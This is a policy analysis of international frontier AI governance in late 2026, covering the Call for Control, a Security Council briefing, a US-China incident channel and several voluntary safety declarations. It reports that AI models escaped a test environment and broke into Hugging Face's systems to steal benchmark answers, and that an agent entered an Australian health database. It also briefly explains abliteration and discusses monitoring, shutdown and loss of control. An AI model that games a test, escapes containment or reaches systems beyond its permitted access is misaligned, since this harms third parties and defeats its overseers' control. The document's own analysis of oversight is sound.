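A licence for allied regulators would leave out China and most other countries. Over the summer of 2026, some governments pursued arrangements open to any state. By late September, the leaders of 20 countries had proposed an international institution for frontier AI, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

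### The summer meetings and China's proposed organisation

The UN's main AI meeting of the summer was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of two bodies the General Assembly created in 2025. The Assembly had scheduled it for Geneva in July, alongside an annual AI summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Delegates could discuss common rules there but could not adopt a standard or even a declaration.

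Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at the July 2025 World AI Conference, which China holds every year in Shanghai. China would like to host the organisation there too. Its members would help developing countries build and use AI, and would bring their rules and technical standards closer together. China's foreign minister made a similar offer on the day of the Evian lunch.

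China's offer of membership could appeal to a country such as Kenya. The coalition that American executives proposed at Evian might give Kenya access to better models, but the United States would probably decide whether Kenya qualified. China sets no such test, and Chinese developers already give away models that nobody can switch off from abroad.

China's organisation, however, looks poorly suited to setting frontier standards. China has emphasised spreading AI much more than testing it, and a government could probably join without learning how DeepSeek or Z.ai check their models before release. As host, China would also have a lot of influence over the staff and agenda. Critics make the same objection to an American body.

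The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, while the United States did. China risks little by taking this position as long as the United States is sure to object, and it has not yet had to decide whether to let UN inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide for a policy dialogue on 23 July, presents the season's meetings as evidence that the two countries were moving apart. Their plans for institutions did diverge, but two months later they agreed on a small practical step.

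### Incidents and appeals that changed the mood

The July breach of Hugging Face later led the European Commission to question OpenAI. It involved two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The models left OpenAI's internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI linked the breach to its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

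The incident exposed a weakness in the risk thresholds that companies set for themselves. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed that threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did, and under the Seoul commitments nobody else has the authority to decide.

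In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for slowing down, which the world does not have. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

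Their reason for going to a government is convincing. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful competitor, so each would want proof that the others had slowed down too. Companies can't easily inspect each other, but a government or an international body might be able to. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, rightly calls the request vague, since the signatories did not say what tools they meant or which countries should help build them. A more specific text might have attracted fewer signatures, which had passed 1,300 by the time Clarke wrote.

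Clarke also reports on the Rome Declaration of 16 July, which came out of a meeting of more than 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, nuclear researchers and religious leaders. They asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into systems that control nuclear weapons. They also wanted measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement in AI unless people can monitor and halt it. The treaty is the more realistic request, because nuclear-armed states already have an interest in keeping humans in control of launch decisions.

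At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI; four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Secretary-General named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. As the session opened, the UN's scientific panel published its own account of the Hugging Face breach. This was a good use of the panel, since many governments had known the story only from OpenAI and the press.

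On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Hugging Face breach had mainly been a problem between two American companies, but this time an American company's system had entered an allied state's computers, which made it much harder to treat such incidents as a domestic American matter.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

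Two days earlier, Albanese had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an international appeal that Norway and Finland started. The leaders who signed it noted that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They made three demands, one each to companies, governments and UN members.

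The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which left outside evaluation optional. But it is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, because only a government can make testing compulsory, and the leaders did not promise to pass any laws. The demand also added little for the signatories in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models.

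The models in the July breach escaped during a test, so testing before release would not have prevented it either. If more countries require dangerous-capability tests, more companies will run them, and some will have poor security. A useful standard would therefore also have to cover how developers isolate models during testing, including models they never plan to release.

The leaders then asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Singapore and Canada can already test advanced models, while Moldova, another signatory, would probably have to rely on someone else's results.

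Incident reporting is the most practical part of this demand, and the July breach gives some idea of how to design it. Hugging Face knew someone had broken in but not who, and OpenAI took several more days to connect the activity to its own tests. A system that collected reports only from developers would have received none during that time. If victims also reported incidents, a central office could ask every developer whether its models had been running tests, and might find the source sooner.

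### An institution to convene states

The leaders' last demand was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This wording does not commit members to creating the institution, and the leaders gave no deadline. The campaign for AI red lines had asked for an operational agreement by the end of 2026. The Call is much more cautious, but its signatories are heads of government and foreign ministers, who could start negotiations.

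Setting standards is the least original of the institution's three tasks, because ISO, the European standards bodies and the network of AI safety institutes already write technical documents. A political body of almost 200 members would probably write worse ones. It could be more useful in choosing which tests governments should require and referring to methods that specialists had written. Countries outside the G7 would have a say in that choice, unlike in the coalition proposed at Evian.

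Verification means checking that another party is keeping a commitment without relying on its word. The word "enable" could cover anything from publishing inspection methods to sending inspectors. Governments have not yet promised each other anything specific about frontier models, so there is also little to verify. The institution would first need such a promise, for example that each state will require its developers' models to pass a test of hacking ability.

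Convening states looks more achievable because it asks governments only to meet. Suppose they agreed on a threshold, such as a model that can break into a well-defended power company without human help. A meeting would still depend on several earlier steps:

1. Someone tests the model, and in most cases the developer will do this first.
2. The developer tells its government or the institution about the result.
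3. Someone with authority decides whether the result crosses the threshold.
4. The institution calls the meeting and gives other states enough information to act on, without teaching them how to carry out the attack.

The leaders did not say who would take any of these steps. In the July case, the process could have stopped at the third step, because OpenAI had not said whether it had reached its own critical level. It could also stop at the second step, because a developer would have commercial reasons to keep quiet and its government might have military reasons.

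International health law offers a model for the missing duty to report. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a state must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. The organisation's head can then convene an emergency committee. The regulations are legally binding, but governments have sometimes been slow to report outbreaks when doing so would hurt their trade. Governments would also be tempted to delay under an AI version, which would work best if testers from other countries could sometimes check a model themselves.

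A meeting could be worthwhile even if the states agreed on nothing. If they met before the developer released the model, banks and power companies could use the time to fix their software. States would have much less reason to meet once a developer had published the model's weights, because nobody could take the weights back.

### Who signed

The official text of 21 September lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed.

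The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Germany and Canada were the only G7 countries on the original list. The statement stayed open to leaders of other countries, so the total may have grown. It is unclear whether or when France joined. The signatories include five of the ten members of the institute network (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore), so they have some of the expertise that an institution would need.

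They have much less control over frontier developers. Canada has Cohere and the United Arab Emirates has G42, but a model that crosses a dangerous threshold will most likely be American or Chinese. An institution with only the Call's current signatories would learn about such a model only when the developer or its government chose to tell it. The Netherlands has some leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines, though using it against the United States would be a very serious step.

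The list is still politically useful. It brings together close American allies, Gulf monarchies, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and two African states. The UAE and Singapore are hard cases for a coalition of trusted nations, but they could join this appeal without anyone deciding whether they were democratic enough. A missing signature doesn't always mean opposition. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

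### The Security Council divides

France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for international security.

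The choice of forum matters because the Security Council can bind every UN member without a treaty. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle, it could similarly require states to make their developers test frontier models. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and the September meeting was a briefing, not a negotiation over a text.

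The table sets out the five permanent members' positions. Most come from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua. The last column is an inference from what each government said.

| Country | Position on 23 September | Likely attitude to an international institution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not turn into global governance | Opposed |
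| China | Countries should cooperate and give development and security equal weight | Possibly in favour, if it is part of the UN |
| Russia | States should decide on controls nationally, and any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus | Opposed, unless every member can block decisions |
| France | Countries should write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism | In favour |
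| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent | Open, but with plans of its own |

The United States took the clearest position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day before the meeting, President Trump had addressed the General Assembly and, according to Roytburg (2026), called AI oversight a "globalist scheme".

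Kratsios had used stronger words at the Council in September 2025, when he said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. His 2026 warning allowed for talks between governments, as long as they did not lead to rules. The change is probably more in tone than in policy, but it is consistent with what the United States agreed with China two days later.

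Russia was closer to the United States than to China. Its representative accepted that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide how. If all international decisions had to rest on consensus, Russia or any other state could block those it disliked. China's ambassador spoke in general terms about solidarity and AI for the benefit of humanity, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. The United States and Russia, two of the five states with a veto, were therefore likely to block a binding resolution, and China's position was too general to show whether it would do the same.

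France had broadened its position since June. At Evian, President Macron described a platform on which democracies would set common standards, whereas at the UN his foreign minister asked all countries to write rules together. These plans can coexist, because a small group could agree on test methods first and offer them to everyone later. However, China is unlikely to adopt finished standards from a group formed to exclude it.

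### What the scientists and executives proposed

The Council invited four speakers from outside government: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. None came from a Chinese developer. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their proposals.

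All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents, with secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed that governments notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim of the July incident, suggested requiring developers to share full agent traces, which record everything an AI agent did.

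Delangue's idea would help investigators the most, because developers may leave embarrassing details out of their summaries. But a full trace of a successful break-in would also show others how to repeat it. Developers could give the complete record to the victim and a few trusted testers, and publish a version without the dangerous parts. Delangue also promoted open-source AI as a way to spread power more evenly, a position that would benefit his company, which hosts open models.

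Bengio made the most demanding proposal, a licensing system for frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Developers would need permission as well as a test result. Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, but the panel's reports may not prescribe policy, so this was a personal recommendation. The licensing proposal conflicts directly with President Trump's executive order on testing. Bengio also asked for international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

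Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. This is a good principle, but it was less persuasive coming from OpenAI, whose models had broken into another company's systems two months before. Xinhua's account mentions no proposal from Altman that anyone outside the company should judge the evidence. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, as he had at Evian.

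Amodei's proposals had changed more since June, when he reportedly wanted a coalition that kept chips from China. He now suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments, along with global standards for testing whether people can misuse a model or lose control of it. These positions are compatible because a government can withhold its best chips from a rival and still agree with it on biological weapons.

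The ban would be easy to sign because it would add little on its own. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state groups. But the convention has no inspection system, and governments have argued for decades about how to create one. A new agreement would achieve more if it required developers to test whether their models can help make a weapon and to block that help, with results that other states could check.

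### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that week. Officials had prepared the AI part of the visit the weekend before, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks were part of wider consultations on trade and the economy, Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

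The White House published the result late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council confirmed it on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
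| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it isn't limited to a future, more powerful technology. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but China kept the old one in its own statement.

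The bigger problem with both versions is that, as Berkowitz notes, it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but this does not mean that either side would have to send them.

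The arrangement does not appear to bind either country. A treaty can have any title, but the states must intend to create legal obligations. Each government issued its own description of the arrangement, and neither published a signed text or a reporting requirement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written a few hours before the fact sheet appeared, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and the fact sheet did not change that. The military part of the summit was more formal. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

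People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in a signed memorandum in 1963, with an annex describing the cables and equipment. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The 1971 agreement would be the better model for AI because it defined an incident and required both countries to report it.

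Even an informal channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. The Chinese government might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick call from Washington could explain the escape and help the hospital stop the agent. But the American government would have to know about the escape first, and in July OpenAI needed time to recognise its own models. China would also have to believe the explanation, and it might not, because a government that had ordered the attack could give the same one.

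A bilateral channel is consistent with the American objection to global governance, because the United States can talk to China without letting a third country see its tests or accepting a standard that someone else wrote. The result is mixed for the countries that signed the Call. The two states with the most capable developers accepted that AI incidents can cross borders, but they did not promise to warn Australia or anyone else.

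On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the next talks were still due that month. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

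## September to December 2026: new voluntary agreements

On 29 September, four days after the White House announced a channel with China for AI incidents, President Trump and six companies signed a safety commitment in Washington. Over the next ten weeks, G7 ministers met on frontier AI, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, the United States and its partners agreed to protect AI supply chains, and King Charles III helped produce a set of principles. Some of the developers' promises went beyond what they had agreed at Seoul, but none of the new texts created a legal duty.

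### The White House commitment

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies that signed it are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

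The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
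3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

This design is sensible and resembles how banks check their own risk-taking. It addresses a common failure in which employees see a danger but nobody senior acts. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Under the new design, a warning like that should reach the board.

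The four layers' main weakness is that they do not specify how safe a model has to be. They include no capability threshold and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, although all six companies had made such a promise when they joined the Seoul commitments. An auditor could find that a company's controls worked as designed even if the design was far too lenient. Unlike banks, these companies also have no government supervisor that can order them to improve.

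The White House announced no penalties. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", saying it is very hard for anyone to get into such complex models. That is a weak reason to avoid outside supervision, because his government's testing centre already evaluates these models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might be able to punish a broken public promise.

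*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told NPR that reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

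Existing law may provide some of the enforcement that voluntary agreements lack. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach, so a court could punish a failure that the White House would not. If a company wrote the four layers into its published safety framework, California could probably enforce them under SB 53.

The companies and the White House's AI task force have since agreed on deadlines, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The internal teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December, and the internal controls and independent committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The order is slightly odd, because the people who check the controls are due a month before the controls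 themselves. But the deadlines are a real improvement on a general promise, because from 1 February anyone can ask each company whether its committee exists.

### The G7 ministers' October meeting

France chaired an online meeting of the G7's digital and technology ministers on 20 October. All seven members, including the United States, took part, along with the European Union and the OECD. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026) gives a detailed account in Japanese, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation of the outcome.

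The outcome was a chair's statement, in which the French government summarised the discussion. Members do not sign a chair's statement, and this one imposed no duties, checks or penalties on them. The ministers discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at every stage, including before putting a model on the market. They considered misuse, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

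The ministers favoured using existing organisations and frameworks, including the network of AI safety institutes, the international and European standards bodies, and the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. By early October, 31 organisations had submitted reports under the second version of that framework. This approach makes progress with little extra effort, but all of the work is voluntary.

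The ministers also raised, as one option, a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious developments in frontier AI, but they did not create it. The G7 already has four groups that deal with parts of the problem, one each for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. A coordinating group would be useful because all four might be involved if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a bank in another country. This was slow progress, given that President Macron had said in June that ministers would finish a platform for common standards at a September meeting.

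The French chair also recognised that the development, deployment and impact of frontier models cross borders, so their opportunities and risks are "inherently global". The chair's statement attributes this point to the French presidency alone. Almost the same sentence appeared three weeks later in the Paris Declaration, which the United States did not sign. The American government may have objected to the sentence in October because it could support an argument for global governance, but France may just have reused its own draft.

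### The Paris Declaration

The most detailed of the new texts is the Paris Declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

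The United States, Germany and Italy did not sign, so only four of the seven G7 members support the declaration. China, India and the European Union did not sign either. Google is probably the most important company that did not sign, because it builds some of the most capable models. The others include Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Amazon and all the Chinese developers. Germany's absence is surprising because its chancellor had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. One German company, Black Forest Labs, and one Italian company, Domyn, signed although their governments did not.

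How much the signatories promised depends on the verb. They "commit" to some actions and "agree" to others. Elsewhere they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" something, accepting its importance without promising to act on it.

| Matter | Who | What they promised | What they only recognised or acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | All | To establish a common framework for testing models and managing risks | The role of existing networks in making results comparable |
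| Test results | All | To publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format, and create a public repository | Nothing |
| Safety standards | All | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Nothing |
| Disclosure and outside testing | Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Nothing |
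| Shutdown | Developers | To have ways of shutting down models within their control | Nothing |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | Nothing | The risk, and the importance of addressing it |
| Internal governance | Developers | To work on a clear structure with independent oversight | The importance of constant monitoring, rigorous red teaming and protection for internal researchers |
| Liability | Governments | Nothing | The need for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage |
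| Incidents | All | Information sharing, reporting and early warning, in general terms | The value of common categories, timely reports and exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure and confidential channels | Nothing |

#### Evaluation and the shared repository

The evaluation framework is meant to include common technical standards, tools and methods that keep up with new models. It would focus on cyber misuse, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories set no deadline and put nobody in charge. Britain, Canada, France and Japan all belong to the network of AI safety institutes and could build on its existing guidance.

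The public repository could contain red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. This would help countries such as Sierra Leone, which cannot easily test frontier models themselves. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a finding is too sensitive to publish, so a developer might withhold a result because it is embarrassing.

Testers would also have to keep the actual hacking tasks out of the repository, as the Canadian institute recommends, or developers might train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

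#### Compliance and outside testing

The promise of "strict compliance" with national safety standards, seemingly the strongest in the declaration, depends on standards whose content the signatories left to each country. They also did not say which country's standards apply to a company that sells its model in all of them. The promise adds little in the EU, where companies already have to obey the AI Act, and the United States has no compulsory federal test to comply with.

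The promise could matter more in a country like Britain, because it also covers standards that a national authority has merely "recognized". If the British government recognised the network's guidance as a standard for hacking tests, OpenAI would have publicly promised to comply with it strictly, even though no British law required it to. OpenAI might comply, or it might reply that it had meant only American standards. A government could try this to find out how seriously the companies took the declaration, since either response would be informative.

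The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies that already let outsiders test their models need not change anything, and other companies can refuse by arguing that testing would be inappropriate. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had asked for mandatory testing in the Call, but they accepted a far weaker version when companies also had to sign.

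#### Shutdown mechanisms and removed safeguards

The developers' clearest new promise is to have mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This fills a gap that critics had found in the Seoul commitments.

The developers promised only to have a shutdown mechanism and did not say what would make them use it. A company also can't shut down a misbehaving model until someone notices the problem, and in July OpenAI needed several days to connect the attack to its own test. A better promise would have added live monitoring and a rule for when to shut a model down.

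The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which leaves out downloaded copies of open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards from these copies, for example through abliteration, which alters the trained parameters so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developers acknowledged this risk but did not promise to address it, and they stressed the benefits of open-weight models for research and safety. Those benefits are real, but Mistral releases open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so both had a commercial reason to avoid stronger wording.

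#### Accountability

All signatories affirmed that each organisation is responsible for AI according to its role, such as building a model or using it. They did not work out what this means in practice. If a Japanese hospital used a French company's AI agent and the agent damaged a network in Canada, the victim would need to know whether to sue the hospital or the developer, and in which country.

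The governments recognised that their laws should clarify such cases, including when harm crosses borders, but did not commit to changing them. They said clearer laws would protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. Both are good aims, though companies and victims may want very different rules.

#### Reporting incidents

On incident reporting, the signatories said they were committed to information sharing and early warning, but they were more cautious about the details. They recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing information about serious ones promptly, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Incident reporting had seemed the easiest subject for a firm promise after the breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia.

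None of this requires a developer to report specific kinds of incidents to a specific person by a deadline. If a signatory's agent broke into a Norwegian power company, the developer could wait weeks to tell the Norwegian government and still argue that it had kept its word. A promise to notify the affected government within 24 hours would have been more useful than another study of possible mechanisms.

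The governments made a firmer promise to offer secure channels where whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This could partly make up for the lack of compulsory reporting, since employees often know about a problem before anyone outside does. The channels would help most if employees in other countries could use them too, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States, which did not sign.

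The declaration includes no inspections, penalties or deadline for signatories to report their progress. Outsiders can easily check whether the repository exists and whether governments have opened their whistleblower channels, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a company can shut down a model in training.

### Pax Silica and the protection of supply chains

On 15 November the US State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed another declaration in San Francisco. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) gives its full title as the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. The coalition's founding text, reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pax Silica Declaration*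 (2025), dates from 11 December 2025.

Pax Silica, unlike the other agreements, is meant to protect what companies need to build and run AI, and to make its members less dependent on China for it. *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a summary of the State Department's announcement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, lists materials, software, components and technical knowledge, as well as ports, transport, communications and energy supplies. The State Department also planned joint working groups on supply chains and the use of AI.

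The San Francisco Declaration sets no safety tests. Secure supply chains can make it harder for a rival to build a model that could shut down a power grid, but they do not make the coalition's own models safer.

News reports disagree about how many governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, counted nine, while Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counted ten. Ten is almost certainly right, because the caption to a State Department photograph in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists all ten: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States.

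The full coalition is much larger, with 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco text later the same week, according to JRJ's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-written report on a Chinese financial website. It is unclear whether they did.

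Like the other agreements, Pax Silica does not legally bind its members. The European Commission described the founding declaration as a political statement, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But members can pursue its aims through existing laws. The United States can punish a company for exporting controlled chips without a licence, but it has no general power to punish one for releasing a model without testing it. Pax Silica may therefore influence companies more than the safety agreements will.

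Pax Silica also shows that the US government was willing to accept the supply-chain part of Dario Amodei's reported proposal at Evian. The United States is leading that coalition while refusing to join one that would set safety standards.

The UAE, India and Singapore, the hard cases for a coalition of trusted nations, all signed in San Francisco. Their potential contribution to the supply chain evidently mattered more than alliances or democracy. Bean reports criticism that the wider coalition is too centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico. Tao cites a Euronews report that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". France's complaint is more significant than the Chinese newspaper's because France is an American ally that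 wants democracies to cooperate on AI.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest of these texts is a set of ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. In September, King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles, and the foundation organised the confidential talks.

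According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people must always control it because the "stakes are ultimate". It should also serve the environment and create fulfilling work. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should share the benefits fairly and remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

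Few people would object to these principles, but they don't specify how honest a model has to be or how to measure its honesty, so two developers could follow them in completely different ways. One passage is more pointed, saying that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". American companies helped write it even though the White House's science adviser had dismissed such risks.

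Ditchley (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose representatives contributed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes several of them as signatories, but contributing to a text is a weaker commitment than signing it. LaCasse also says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. There is little reason to think they are, because Ditchley says they do not aim to "prescribe a regulatory system" and announced no checks or penalties.

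The principles might still influence engineers and future lawmakers, but most of the work of writing a standard remains to be done. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing and monitoring the system.

### Who joined what

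The first table covers the main governments and includes the Call for Control. The San Francisco column shows only the first ten signatories.

| Government | Call for Control, by 22 September | G7 talks on AI security, 20 October | Paris Declaration, 9 November | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
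| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Italy | No | Yes | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No | No |
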